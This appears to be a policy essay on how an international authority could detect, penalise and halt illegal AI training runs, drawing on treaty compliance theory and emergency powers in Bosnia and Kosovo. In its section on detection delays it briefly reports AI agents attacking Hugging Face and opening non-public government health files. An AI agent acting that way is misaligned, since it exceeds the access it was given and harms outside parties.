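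There is also evidence that small projects gain less from algorithmic progress than large ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained small models with and without the main inventions of the past decade. Earlier research had put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold, but at small scales the team could account for less than a hundredfold, or about 1.5-fold a year, because the most important inventions help more in larger training runs. Their models had at most 29 million parameters, however, so applying this result to runs of 10^24 FLOP requires a great deal of extrapolation.

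*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), however, estimates that the progress shared by all developers was only 7.5-fold over the period it covers, while the computation needed to reach modest levels of capability fell by up to 8,000-fold, partly because of methods that particular developers kept to themselves. A violator who hired people who knew such methods might therefore do much better than the published methods would suggest.

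A cap on training might itself slow this progress. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which new methods help only developers who keep adding computation, so capabilities eventually stagnate under a fixed limit. But it also suggests another reading of the evidence from Gundlach and colleagues, in which researchers found methods suited to huge runs because they were working on huge runs. Under a cap, they would have good reason to look for methods suited to small runs, which is why MIRI's agreement would ban such research.

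AI systems that do research could also speed up AI progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI improving its own software while the number of chips and human researchers stays fixed. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations, and the rate of efficiency gains was the largest source of uncertainty. The model leaves out any shortage of computation for training and experiments, which a cap would create, so 49% is probably too high for a world with an enforced agreement. The result is still a reason not to treat the threefold trend as an upper limit.

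A sudden jump in training efficiency would be harder to handle than steady progress. Ho's 2024 study estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone produced a 7.2-fold gain. A similar invention would cut training time on 16 chips from five years to about eight months, possibly before the authority had heard of it.

Even at a steady threefold gain, the coalition would have to lower its 16-chip limit to less than one chip within three years to keep the same protection. Barnett (2026), one of Scher's co-authors on the agreement, concedes in *The Closing Window* that governing AI through chips would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a dangerous model. Fast inspectors can help only in the years before that point.

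### How long did people take to notice in 2026?

The incidents of 2026 suggest that detecting a problem can take longer than a training run. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its August technical report. That was nine days after the attack began, long enough for 10,000 chips to complete three training runs of 10^24 FLOP.

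OpenAI was in an unusually good position to find out because it owned the agents and the machines, it held the logs, and the victim had raised the alarm. An outside authority would have had none of these advantages unless it already had monitors on site.

Governments can wait much longer to learn of an incident. In June an AI agent reportedly opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not hear of it until September. In those at least two months, 1,000 chips could have finished two illegal runs. The attacks that Anthropic announced on 30 July happened during tests dating back to April.

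These cases are only a rough guide to illegal training. An agent that opens a file leaves a few lines in a log, while 1,000 H100s training for a month draw about 700 kilowatts throughout. Inspectors with power meters at a declared data centre could notice an unexpected run within hours. At an undeclared site, they would depend on intelligence services and whistleblowers, and a delay like Australia's seems quite possible. Diplomatic delays would follow, and these lasted for years in the nuclear cases.

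An authority could use drills to measure how quickly it can respond before an emergency occurs. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) proposes an emergency system with detection, an alarm and a halt, along with regular drills in which regulators would time how long they need to stop a training run or withdraw a model from use. A drill should lose little work, since the developer can resume from the last saved copy. It would also show which contacts cannot be reached outside working hours. Drills would be most useful at declared sites, because finding undeclared ones is hard to rehearse.

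### How large must a penalty be?

Suppose a government is deciding whether to start an illegal run. This is another illustration, with four quantities:

- G is what it gains if nobody detects the breach in time.
- p is the chance that somebody does detect it in time, meaning early enough to stop the project.
- S is the cost of the penalty to the violator.
- c is the chance that other states actually impose the penalty.

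The government gets G with probability 1 − p, and with probability p it loses the project and faces an expected penalty of c × S. The breach does not pay if

p × c × S > (1 − p) × G.

If the chance of detection is one half, S has to exceed G when the penalty is certain, and 4G when other states impose it in one case out of four.

| Chance of timely detection | Penalty needed if it is certain | Penalty needed if c is 0.25 |
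|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4G | 16G |
| 0.5 | G | 4G |
| 0.8 | 0.25G | G |

Raising the chance of detection from 0.5 to 0.8 reduces the necessary penalty from 4G to G. Making the penalty certain has the same effect. The authority could probably improve detection more easily, since it can hire inspectors and install meters itself, whereas the certainty of sanctions depends on what other governments are willing to do.

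The formula also shows how little a fine can deter. The EU can fine a company with a turnover of €20 billion at most €600 million. If a violation has a 50% chance of being detected and the Commission always imposes the maximum, the threat of a fine outweighs a gain of up to €600 million. If the Commission imposes the maximum only a quarter of the time, the threat outweighs a gain of only up to €150 million.

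Raising the penalty S tends to lower c, the chance that states will impose it, because sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them and governments hesitate to ruin a trading partner over evidence that might be wrong. With even odds of detection, a penalty of 5G that states impose a fifth of the time only balances the gain, while a penalty of 2G that they impose four times out of five deters comfortably. This is a good argument for moderate penalties that take effect automatically, as the snapback sanctions on Iran did.

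### Why stopping the project matters more

The calculation assumes that timely detection ends the project. If the authority can only punish, the violator keeps G whether or not anyone detects the breach, so the penalty has to satisfy p × c × S > G. With a half chance of detection and a quarter chance of punishment after detection, S has to exceed 8G instead of 4G. Even if detection were certain, S would have to exceed 4G. An authority that always detected illegal runs and stopped them in time would need no penalty, because nobody could gain from starting an illegal run.

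The difference between penalizing a run and stopping it becomes decisive when a government expects the finished model to give it permanent military superiority. Other states cannot take away more than the government already has, so S has an upper limit, which G may exceed. Success would also reduce c, because a state with such a lead could defy sanctions or threaten anyone who proposed them. No penalty will then deter the government from trying. Stopping the run still protects everyone else, whatever the government's reasons for starting it.

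A company's directors could reason in the same way and accept the risk of bankruptcy rather than let a competitor reach the same goal first.

The size of G depends on what leaders believe about the technology. Scher and colleagues regard the gain as an illusion because they expect superintelligence to kill everyone, including its makers. A government that agreed would have no reason to cheat. Barnett argues similarly that leaders worried enough to restrain their own developers would probably also be worried enough to enforce the rules against others. That is plausible for the states that lead the coalition, but the most likely violator is a government that does not share the worry, or stopped sharing it after a new leader took office. This is why Scher and colleagues want to keep military action available as a last resort.

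Timing also matters because a finished model is much harder to control than an unfinished training run. A few chips can run a finished model, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, partly because training spreads copies across many machines. Once a dangerous model exists, the authority would have to monitor every cluster that could run it, perhaps indefinitely.

An authority can make sure that the halt comes first by responding faster or by lengthening the breakout time. Scher and colleagues considered a harsher agreement that would have decommissioned existing chips and the factories that make them. A state that broke it might then have needed a decade or more to rebuild. They rejected this because the world would have lost the use of AI that they consider safe, but they would let the Council limit yearly chip production so that no member could build up a large reserve.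 Such limits matter more for an authority with slow procedures than for one that can shut down a site overnight.

A mistaken halt also does much less damage than mistaken sanctions, because the developer loses only some days. So the authority could reasonably stop a training run on weaker evidence than it would need to punish anyone. The danger is that a rival government would raise repeated false alarms to slow a company down, since losing a week every month would put it at a disadvantage.

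### Do treaties need penalties at all?

Many scholars of international law would say that this kind of calculation misunderstands why states break treaties. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes make the best-known version of this argument in the article *On Compliance* (1993) and the book *The New Sovereignty* (1995). They think governments usually mean to keep their agreements, partly because they negotiated terms they could accept and partly because officials follow established rules by default. In their view, most breaches come from ambiguous wording, or from states that lack the money, staff or control over private companies to do what they promised. They recommend demanding regular reports, talking through disputed cases and helping states that are struggling. They think a treaty can't depend on sanctions, because sanctions are too costly and governments are too reluctant to use them.

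George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom answered in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that compliance was high, but thought this was largely because most treaties were shallow, requiring little more than states would have done anyway. A deeper treaty, which requires states to change their behavior a lot, gives them more to gain by cheating (a higher G, in the terms used above), so it needs a larger or more certain penalty. High compliance with shallow treaties is therefore weak evidence of how states would behave under a deep one.

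MIRI's agreement would demand far more than ordinary treaties do. The United States would have to give up its lead in AI, and both powers would have to halt work they consider vital to their security and economies. The compliance record of ordinary treaties is therefore poor evidence that the two powers would obey this one without fear of the consequences of breaking it.

The Chayeses could point to the INF Treaty, which was also deep and had no list of penalties. The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. But each knew that if it was caught cheating, the other could start building missiles again, and Downs and his co-authors would count that threat as enforcement. The threat works when a cheater gains little before the other side catches up, but in AI a head start of a few months might be worth a great deal.

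Both sides are right about some of the breaches an AI authority would face:

| Breach | Likely cause | Better approach |
|---|---|---|
| A developer reports an incident late because it did not know what its agents had done | Incapacity | Better monitoring, with a small fine if it happens again |
| A poor country overlooks a cluster of 30 chips | Incapacity | Money and technical help |
| A company continues training an old model and disputes which limit applies | Ambiguity, perhaps convenient | A quick ruling, with the run paused meanwhile |
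| A state hides a large run in a military site | Deliberate choice | Stop the run, then impose the penalty |

OpenAI's nine-day delay in July fits the Chayeses' account quite well, since nothing suggests the company wanted its agents to attack anyone, while a secret run in Nevada fits Downs's account.

In practice a government caught cheating will claim that it misread the rules or lost track of its chips. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 did not allow one. The Soviet government insisted that it was for tracking objects in space. In 1989 it admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the station, which it had never finished. Diplomacy worked, but it took six years, and the United States could wait that long because the unfinished radar could not be used.

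An authority cannot spend six years, or even six weeks, establishing a government's motives while a training run continues. It can order a halt without knowing them and needs them only to decide on the penalty. The help that the Chayeses recommend and the punishment that Downs and his co-authors think necessary can both wait until the chips have been switched off.

Preventing a violation is even better than responding to it quickly. Ronald Mitchell's 1994 study of oil tankers found that captains widely ignored limits on how much oil they could discharge at sea, where hardly anyone was watching. Owners almost always obeyed a later rule requiring new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, although the tanks were expensive. Surveyors could see whether a ship had them before it sailed, and an owner without the right certificate had trouble getting insurance or entering a port. An AI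 authority could get a similar effect by checking large clusters before their owners switch them on.

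## Who should declare an emergency, and who can end it?

An authority uses an emergency power when it switches off a developer's chips on suspicion and examines the proof afterwards. Trieste's Governor would have had such a power with no time limit, but he never took office. International officials used emergency powers in Bosnia from 1997 and in Kosovo from 1999. They could act within hours, as an AI authority would have to, and some of their measures lasted for many years.

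### Six choices

Anyone drafting an emergency power has to settle six questions. The table gives a narrow and a broad answer to each, for an AI authority run by a director and a council of member states.

| Choice | Narrow answer | Broad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A run has passed a stated amount of computation without approval | The director thinks a run is dangerous |
| Who decides | A majority of the council | The director alone |
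| Measures | Switch off the chips and seal the saved copies | Whatever the director finds appropriate |
| Time limit | A few days | None |
| Review | An independent court can annul the order | The director reconsiders it on request |
| Ending | The order lapses unless the council renews it | The order stands until the council ends it |

Lawyers analyse national states of emergency in much the same way. *Human Rights in Times of Emergency* (Binder, Cerna and colleagues, 2025) covers in turn the threshold for an emergency, its declaration, its duration and the control of those who use emergency powers.

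A treaty can let one person declare an emergency after consulting others. At the World Health Organization (WHO), the Director-General alone declares an international health emergency, after hearing a committee of experts. He can then only make recommendations, which lapse after three months unless he extends them. In January 2020 the committee on the new coronavirus was split, and he waited a week before declaring an emergency. In July 2022 he declared one over mpox, although his committee leaned against it by nine to six.

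The coronavirus emergency lasted until May 2023. That may well have been right, but the three-month limit can't have restrained the Director-General much, since he also decided on extensions.

### What a veto does to an expiry date

An emergency order can either lapse unless the council renews it or stand until the council votes to end it. The choice hardly matters if a simple majority decides and nobody abstains, because the majority gets its way under both rules. But if some members have a veto, any one of them can end an order by blocking its renewal under the first rule, or keep it in force indefinitely by blocking the vote to end it under the second.

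Suppose that there are five veto holders, that each has an 80% chance of wanting the order to continue, and that they decide independently. If it needs renewal, the order survives with a probability of

0.8^5 ≈ 33%.

If it stands until they vote to end it, the probability is

1 − 0.2^5 ≈ 99.97%.

Real governments watch each other and trade votes, so these figures only illustrate how much the default matters.

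In 1999 the UN Security Council had one mission in the Balkans that would end unless renewed, and set up another that would continue unless the Council ended it. UN peacekeepers had guarded Macedonia's borders for several years under a mandate that needed regular renewal. In February China vetoed the renewal, a few weeks after Macedonia had recognised Taiwan, and the mission ended although Macedonia wanted it to stay and there was fighting next door in Kosovo. In June the Council set up a mission in Kosovo for 12 months, "to continue thereafter unless the Security Council decides otherwise". Kosovo declared independence in 2008, but Russia could block any decision to close the mission, and it was still there in 2025 with few of its powers left. The Iran snapback was designed to use the same asymmetry, in which a veto favours whatever happens by default.

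If the United States and China both had a veto in an AI authority, and emergency orders expired unless renewed, either country could free its own developer by vetoing renewal when the first order ran out. If orders instead stayed in force until the authority voted to end them, either could keep the other's developer shut down indefinitely. Both governments would probably prefer orders that expire, though these give weaker protection against a dangerous training run.

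### Bosnia's interim measures

The Dayton agreement of 1995 ended a war in Bosnia that had killed about 100,000 people. It left a weak central state over two largely self-governing halves, the Serb-run Republika Srpska and a federation of Bosniaks (Bosnian Muslims) and Croats. Each of the three peoples could block national laws. A foreign High Representative was to coordinate the civilian side of the peace settlement and have the final say on how to interpret it. The agreement gave him tasks such as monitoring and facilitating, but did not mention making laws.

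For two years Bosnia's leaders could not agree on a flag. In December 1997 the Peace Implementation Council, a group of 55 states and agencies that supports the peace settlement, met in Bonn and "welcomed" the High Representative's intention to make binding decisions. These "Bonn powers" let him dismiss officials who broke their commitments and impose interim measures when the parties were deadlocked. One of his aides admitted in 1998, "we don't know what we can't do". Within months of the Bonn meeting, he had imposed a citizenship law, the flag and the design of the banknotes.

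Szewczyk (2010), in the EUISS paper *The EU in Bosnia and Herzegovina*, counts 895 decisions under these powers from 1997 to 2009.

| Subject | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Dismissals and suspensions | 183 |
| Judicial reform | 182 |
| Property, refugees and reconciliation | 119 |
| State symbols and constitutional matters | 111 |
| War crimes suspects | 111 |
| The economy | 95 |
| The Federation and the city of Mostar | 76 |
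| The media | 18 |

The yearly number peaked at 158 in 2004 and fell to 12 in 2008. The count of dismissals is probably too low. On one day in June 2004, the High Representative, Paddy Ashdown, dismissed about 60 Bosnian Serb politicians and officials over the failure to arrest war crimes suspects, but the list has only six dismissals for that year. The rest are presumably among the 85 decisions listed under "war crimes suspects".

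Szewczyk considers the powers legitimate on the whole, because they kept the state working when its own vetoes would have paralysed it. In a 2009 poll, about 60% of Bosniaks and Croats thought the office still necessary, while 63% of Serbs disagreed. Szewczyk would keep the powers for preserving peace, human rights and the democratic process, with a formal hearing before they are used, but he finds their use for economic decisions hard to justify. This is a reasonable defence of letting an official break a deadlock, though it does less to explain why the official's measures were so hard to end.

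Under the terms agreed in Bonn, an interim measure would last until Bosnia's Presidency or Council of Ministers adopted its own decision consistent with the peace. But the Presidency had one member from each main ethnic group, and each member could block a decision, so a measure that any one group liked was likely to stay. Later High Representatives removed even this way of ending a measure. In 2023, the High Representative imposed a change to the criminal code on an interim basis, until parliament adopts it "without amendment and with no conditions attached", which means parliament can end the interim measure only by making it permanent (Pepic 2025, *Ending the OHR's "Bonn Powers" to save Bosnia and Herzegovina (again)*).

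Measures against individuals also lasted. In August 2014, the Office of the High Representative (OHR) announced that it was lifting a November 1999 ban on Mirsad Veladžić. Decisions also remain in force after the High Representative who made them leaves. After a change of High Representative in July 2026, Jerković (2026) wrote in *PIC traga za novim imenom, ko će u fotelju Christiana Schmidta?* that earlier decisions were not in danger.

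### Who could overrule the High Representative?

An official dismissed by Bosnia's High Representative could not get the decision reversed unless the High Representative changed his mind. Bosnia's Constitutional Court decided in 2000 that it could review the content of a law the High Representative imposed but not his authority to impose it. In 2006 it went further and ruled that Bosnia had denied two dismissed politicians an effective remedy. High Representative Christian Schwarz-Schilling responded in March 2007 with an order that barred any court case challenging a High Representative's decisions unless the High Representative consented. *The Illegality of the Bonn Powers* (2022), by the BiH Dayton Project, which campaigns against those powers, says the order nullified the court's ruling, and that description seems fair.

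In 2007 the European Court of Human Rights declined to hear a case brought by a group of officials whom the High Representative had dismissed in 2004. It reasoned that he was exercising powers delegated by the Security Council, so his acts were attributable to the UN and outside the Court's jurisdiction. The Court therefore did not rule on whether the dismissals were justified.

In 2005 the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, objected that the High Representative dismissed people without a fair hearing or an appeal. It proposed that independent lawyers review his decisions until the powers could end. Pepic quotes the Council of Europe as finding it "certainly not a normal situation that an unelected foreigner exercises such powers".

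Pepic also argues that the powers never had a legal basis, since the peace agreement did not contain them and the Security Council's resolutions only "reaffirmed" what the Bonn conference had said. Szewczyk reads the same resolutions as an endorsement under Chapter VII. The European Court's decision supports Szewczyk on this point, though a treaty that spelled out the powers would have avoided the dispute.

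### Dodik's defiance and an acting American

In June 2023 Republika Srpska's parliament voted for a law to stop publishing the High Representative's decisions. Christian Schmidt, the German politician who then held the office, annulled the vote and made it a crime to obstruct his decisions, punishable by six months to five years in prison. The president of Republika Srpska, Milorad Dodik, signed parliament's law anyway.

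In February 2025 a Bosnian state court sentenced Dodik to a year in prison and barred him from office for six years. In April, when state police came to arrest him in a separate case, Republika Srpska's own police stopped them. He lost the presidency in August after his appeal failed, and paid a fine instead of going to prison. Schmidt's order eventually worked, but it took two years and needed a domestic court to enforce it.

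Unlike earlier opponents of the office, Dodik could argue that the Security Council had not endorsed the High Representative, Schmidt, though it had endorsed all of his predecessors. Neither Russia nor China recognised Schmidt, according to Mondo's *Minić*, which relays the Russian agency TASS. Schmidt announced his resignation on 10 May 2026 and left on 1 July. N1's *Schmidt* reports Dodik's claim that American pressure forced Schmidt out after a bargain between Republika Srpska and the Trump administration, but Dodik has good reason to present the departure as his own victory.

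The office's sponsors could not agree on a successor to Christian Schmidt. In June, France, Germany and Britain turned down the United States' candidate (Rathfelder 2026, *Nachfolge von Christian Schmidt*), the Italian diplomat Antonio Zanardi Landi, whom Italy also supported. The United States would not accept René Troccaz, the Frenchman whom France and Germany wanted. A 14 July deadline passed, and five months after Schmidt's departure there was still no successor, according to Mondo's *Počinje dvodnevno zasjedanje PIC-a u Sarajevu*. Schmidt's deputy, the American diplomat Louis Crishock, has been acting High Representative since 1 July. He said in December that he would carry out the full mandate until there was a consensus on somebody else, N1's *Acting High Representative Louis Crishock urges Bosnia's leaders to tackle reforms* reports.

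Bosnia avoided a vacancy like Trieste's because a deputy could step in. But Washington has little reason to compromise, because an American now holds the powers of a post that had always gone to a European, and holds them for as long as the disagreement lasts. An AI treaty that lets a deputy act should probably require that the deputy come from a country that cannot veto the appointment.

### Detention by executive order in Kosovo

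NATO's air war forced Serbian troops out of Kosovo in June 1999, and the Security Council put the territory under a UN mission, UNMIK. UNMIK's first regulation gave the head of the mission all legislative and executive authority, including the administration of the courts. He also commanded the international police, more than 4,000 officers at their peak, so unlike the Saar's commission, he did not depend on local men to carry out his orders.

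In February 2001 a bomb destroyed a bus carrying Serbs in Kosovo and killed at least ten people. In March a panel of UN-appointed international judges ordered the release of three suspects for lack of evidence. Hans Haekkerup, the head of the UN mission in Kosovo, kept them in prison by executive order. The mission argued that Kosovo was still in an emergency and that the intelligence against the men could not be shown to a court.

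After protests from Kosovo's ombudsperson and others, Haekkerup created a commission in August to review such detentions. Its three members, whom he appointed, approved the detention until 19 December. The commission's mandate then ran out, and Kosovo's Supreme Court freed the men, who had been held for about nine months. The intelligence may have been sound, but until then only people Haekkerup had chosen could check it. An AI authority that halts a run on a tip from a spy agency would face the same question of who may see the evidence.

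In 2006 the UN mission in Kosovo (UNMIK) set up a Human Rights Advisory Panel to hear complaints against itself. The panel received 527, many about murders and disappearances that UN police had failed to investigate properly. It found violations in most of the cases it decided, but it could only advise, and UNMIK never paid the compensation it recommended. In 2009 the panel was considering the deaths of two protesters whom UN police had hit with rubber bullets. UNMIK then changed the panel's rules, which forced it to set the case aside for several years.

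The complainants had no better forum, because the European Court also declined to judge the international presence in Kosovo. UNMIK could alter the panel's rules, ignore its findings and decide how long it existed. A body that reviews an AI authority's emergency orders would need its own budget and a treaty provision establishing it that the director cannot change.

### When do international bodies give such powers back?

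*International authority and the emergency problematique* (Kreuder-Sonnen, 2019) examines what happens to emergency powers that international bodies assume in a crisis, usually without a clear legal basis. In what it calls an "authority leap", a body takes on functions that belonged to someone else and overrides rights of the states or people under it, justifying both by necessity. Afterwards, those who gained from the leap try to make the new powers permanent (a "ratchet"), and those who lost push for a rollback.

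| Emergency measure | What followed |
|---|---|
| The Security Council orders all states to pass laws against terrorist finance, 2001 | Ratchet: it legislated again in 2004, 2014 and 2017 |
| The Security Council freezes terrorism suspects' assets without a hearing | Rollback: it added procedural safeguards |
| WHO issues travel warnings over SARS, 2003 | Ratchet: members wrote emergency powers into its rules in 2005 |
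| WHO declares swine flu a pandemic, 2009 | Rollback: members demanded more transparency and rules on conflicts of interest |
| EU institutions and the International Monetary Fund impose budget cuts on indebted states, from 2010 | Mostly ratchet: a treaty change anchored the bailout fund and its strict conditions |

Powerful members have an advantage in disputes over ending an emergency. A permanent member of the Security Council can veto the repeal of a measure it likes. Officials often hold the secret information used to justify the emergency, so critics cannot easily prove it is over. Courts tend to defer, as the EU's top court did in 2012 when it upheld the bailout fund during the euro crisis.

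Power alone does not explain which emergency measures last, though. The United States and most other permanent members wanted to keep both of the Security Council's measures, but only one survived intact. Kreuder-Sonnen argues in *International Organizations' Emergency Powers*, published by E-International Relations, that supporters have to persuade an audience that the powers are proportionate, while opponents have to persuade it that they are not. Which argument sounds credible depends on whether people still feel the threat, whether the measures seem to have worked, and how badly they hurt recognised rights.

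The laws against terrorist finance passed these tests because fear of terrorism was still strong in 2004 and the burden fell on states. Brazil, India and Pakistan were among the states that objected, but they got only small changes. The asset freezes did worse because they hit named people who could not defend themselves, and the sense of crisis had faded by the time the dispute peaked. SARS infected 8,096 people and killed 774, but the outbreak ended within months, so WHO could present its warnings as a success even though China had resisted them. Governments had bought large stocks of drugs for swine flu, which turned out to be fairly mild.

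Vabulas (2020), in *Christian Kreuder-Sonnen. 2019. Emergency Powers of International Organizations*, objects that a power that survives the crisis may simply be a sensible reform, as the 2005 International Health Regulations arguably were. Vabulas also suggests that the theory might amount to the rather obvious claim that small changes last and large ones do not, and notes that the public complains at least as often that international bodies do too little in a crisis as that they do too much.

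The EU case is also more mixed than it looked in early 2019, when Kreuder-Sonnen wrote that the lenders still had a veto over Greek legislation. Greece had completed its last bailout programme in August 2018 and regained most of its freedom to legislate, but the fund remains. These cases are too few to settle how much persuasion matters compared with power, but they make it doubtful that emergency powers go away by themselves.

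The theory suggests a ratchet, in which an AI authority would tend to keep its emergency powers after the emergency ended. People would still fear dangerous models after any one halt, and a halt mainly burdens companies and governments rather than individuals whose rights courts readily recognise. A series of false alarms would have the opposite effect, as swine flu did. Kreuder-Sonnen also thinks that an international body needs at least the silent consent of its strongest members to assume such powers. If so, an authority without written emergency powers might improvise them against a company in Brazil but would be unlikely to do so against one in the United States.

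### Kadi and the seven-year wait for a court

The best-known case in the rollback of the asset freezes involved Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman who won in the European Court of Justice in 2008. In October 2001, a Security Council committee had put him on its list of people linked to al-Qaeda. The committee decided by consensus, so a single member could block his removal.

Kadi could not sue the Security Council, but he could challenge the EU regulation that carried out its order in Europe. The judgment came in September 2008, nearly seven years after the freeze began, and left the freeze in place for up to three months so the EU could correct its mistake. The European Commission sent Kadi the UN's summary of reasons, considered his reply and listed him again that November.

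A lower EU court annulled the new listing in 2010, and the Court of Justice upheld that result in July 2013, as Diritti Comparati's *Kadi II, or the happy ending of K’s trial* recounts. The judges examined each reason and found evidence for none of them because the Commission had only the UN's summary, as European Sanctions' *The ECJ’s judgment in Kadi II* (2013) explains. The Commission had relied on the UN to freeze a man's assets for years without being shown the file.

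By then the UN had taken Kadi off its list, in October 2012, after an ombudsperson reviewed his case. The Security Council had created the ombudsperson's office in 2009 to examine such cases. At first, removing someone still required every member of the committee to agree. Since 2011, if the ombudsperson recommends removal, the listing lapses after 60 days unless the committee agrees unanimously to keep it or a member takes the case to the Council, where any permanent member can veto a decision to keep it.

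*European Commission Et Al. V. Kadi (E.C.J.)* (2017) objects that the judgments opened a major gap in the UN's sanctions, which work only if every country applies them. Courts in California or Shanghai could open a similar gap in an AI treaty if each judged the authority's halts by its own law. A single treaty court would avoid that, but national judges would probably respect it only if it could see the evidence, in closed session if necessary.

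The larger problem is that courts are slow. Kadi waited almost seven years for his first victory, while a training run may last a month. Even a fast court would often rule after the halt was over. It can still decide whether the developer should be compensated, and an official who expects to explain an order to judges will presumably take more care over it.

### A halt order for a training run

The following design tries to keep Haekkerup's speed without his freedom from review. All its numbers are illustrations.

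| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Immediate halt | The director can stop a run at once if it exceeds its approved limit, if the monitoring equipment goes dark, or if tests reveal a capability on an agreed list. The order covers only the chips, the saved copies and the logs. |
| Confirmation | A council of 15 hears the developer and votes within five days, by simple majority and without vetoes. If it does not confirm the halt, the run resumes. |
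| Expiry | A confirmed halt ends after 30 days unless the council renews it by the same majority. |
| Compensation | The treaty's court can order payment for a halt that had no reasonable basis or lasted too long. |

If real breaches are rare, most halts would be mistakes, even with a very good alarm. Suppose inspectors monitor 1,000 large runs a year, of which two are real breaches, and the alarm catches 90% of breaches and wrongly flags 1% of the other runs. It would flag about 10 runs that had no breach (998 × 0.01) and 1.8 that did (2 × 0.9), so a director who halted every flagged run would be wrong about five times out of six. That is bearable if a mistaken halt lasts a few days, but would be intolerable if it lasted nine months, as the prisoners' detention in Kosovo did.

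If the director alone can order an immediate halt, a government could try to gain control of that power. A rival of the developer could feed the director false intelligence or promise them a good job afterwards. Requiring a second signature would make this harder, but it would also give the second person a veto, and under MIRI's agreement that person would be an American or a Chinese official. It seems better to leave the decision with the director and keep the permitted measures few. A corrupt director could then delay a company but not delete its model or take over its business. The treaty should also forbid a second halt of the same run on the same evidence.

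Five days is too short for 15 diplomats to understand a training log before they vote on whether to confirm an emergency halt. The only people who understand it by then will work for the developer or the director, so most members may vote with their allies. A standing panel of outside engineers could examine the logs and report on the third day, which would help honest members. The deadline also rewards a developer who hands over nothing and waits for the halt to lapse, so the five days should start only when the inspectors have the logs.

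The danger from a model does not end when an emergency halt expires after 30 days. If the developer still has the saved copies and a majority has grown tired of the dispute, the training run resumes. An emergency halt makes more sense as a temporary measure until an ordinary decision is made, such as refusing the run a licence, which can last as long as the reasons for it. That works only if the violator's government cannot block the ordinary decision. If it can, the violator would be able to resume the run after a month's delay. A longer first period, even the 90 days that the International Seabed Authority's Secretary-General can get for an emergency measure, would only postpone the same vote.

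A director who has to pay compensation for mistakes will hesitate to halt the largest runs, which matter most. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, 100,000 idle chips cost $4.8 million a day. A five-day halt would cost $24 million, and ten such mistakes a year would cost $240 million, a large share of what a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency spends. The record of the UN mission in Kosovo (UNMIK) suggests that an authority will not pay voluntarily. The money should therefore come from a separate fund, controlled by the court, that every developer pays into when it registers a large run.

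The fund could cover the cost of idle chips but probably not a company's lost lead over its competitors. Nobody can measure that lead reliably, and for a developer close to the front it may be worth more than the chips. One mistaken halt could empty the fund if the court counts the lost lead, but if the court leaves it out, developers will press their governments to keep them outside the director's authority.

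## Who would carry out the authority's orders, and may they use force?

After the director of an AI authority orders a halt, someone has to switch off the chips. The host country's police or an international corps could do it. Manufacturers could also build chips that stop automatically when their licence expires. If none of that works, another state could attack the data centre.

| Method | Who commands | Who can arrest people | If the host state refuses |
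|---|---|---|---|
| National police and courts | The host government | Its own police | The run continues until other states change the government's mind |
| Standing international corps | A commander who answers to the authority | The corps, if local law or the Security Council gives it the power | The corps stays out or fights its way in |
| Licensed chips | Whoever holds the digital keys | Nobody | The chips stop when the licence expires, if the lock holds |
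| Armed action | The attacking government | Usually nobody | The attack goes ahead anyway |

### Police who answer to the host

Nearly all treaties leave searches and arrests to national police, and MIRI's agreement does too. Local police would look for hidden chips, and foreign inspectors could accompany them. In the seminar talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) expects most owners to declare their chips because companies mostly obey the law. He is less confident that foreigners could verify how hard another country's police are looking.

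Using the government's own officers is the best arrangement available when that government wants a training run stopped. The officers know the area, a judge can issue a warrant the same day, and the staff will usually do what a local officer tells them. The owner can also go to court. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could move private chips into monitored sites under the Fifth Amendment, which lets the government take property for public purposes if it pays the owner.

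But a legislature can pass a law that undercuts its government's treaty promises. Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 US act that made companies comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention. It lets the President refuse any inspection that may threaten national security, although the Convention gives an accused state no right to refuse. Congress would probably want a similar clause in an AI law, and the President could easily use it to refuse an inspection of a large data centre.

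International criminal courts show that outside pressure can get a reluctant police force to make arrests, but that it can take years. The International Criminal Court has no officers of its own. When Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, visited South Africa in June 2015, the government let him fly home despite the Court's warrant and an order from a South African judge. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had no police either, yet by July 2011 none of the 161 people it had indicted was still at large. NATO soldiers arrested some of them in Bosnia. Serbia handed over its former president, Slobodan Milošević, the day before a conference of aid donors in 2001. It arrested the Bosnian Serb general Ratko Mladić in 2011, when it wanted to join the EU, almost sixteen years after the tribunal indicted him.

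### Why the UN never got its army

Article 43 of the UN Charter was meant to keep the Security Council from depending on volunteers. Members were to sign agreements promising it troops, bases and rights of passage. The soldiers would have stayed in their national armies until the Council called for them. A Military Staff Committee, made up of the five permanent members' chiefs of staff, would then have directed them.

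In 1946 the Council asked this committee to work out the principles. Its report of April 1947 contained 41 draft articles, and the five members agreed on only 25. The Soviet Union wanted every permanent member to contribute the same number of soldiers, ships and aircraft. The others wanted each to supply what it had most of, which would have made the air and sea forces largely American. The Soviet Union also wanted the troops to stay in their own countries until needed and go home within 90 days of an operation, while the Western powers wanted to use bases abroad. The United States estimated that the force would need 20 divisions and 3,800 aircraft, and the Soviet Union estimated 12 divisions and 1,200 aircraft. By the summer of 1948 the committee had given up.

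These seemingly technical disputes reflected each side's worry that the other would use the UN's flag to station troops where it wanted them. The force also had no job that both sides badly needed done, and the veto meant it could never act against either of them.

The Council has borrowed soldiers for each mission ever since, and governments' advance promises of troops have been unreliable. In May 1994, during the genocide in Rwanda, the Council voted to enlarge its small force there. Nineteen governments had promised to keep troops on standby for the UN, but none agreed to send any.

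### What could an international corps do?

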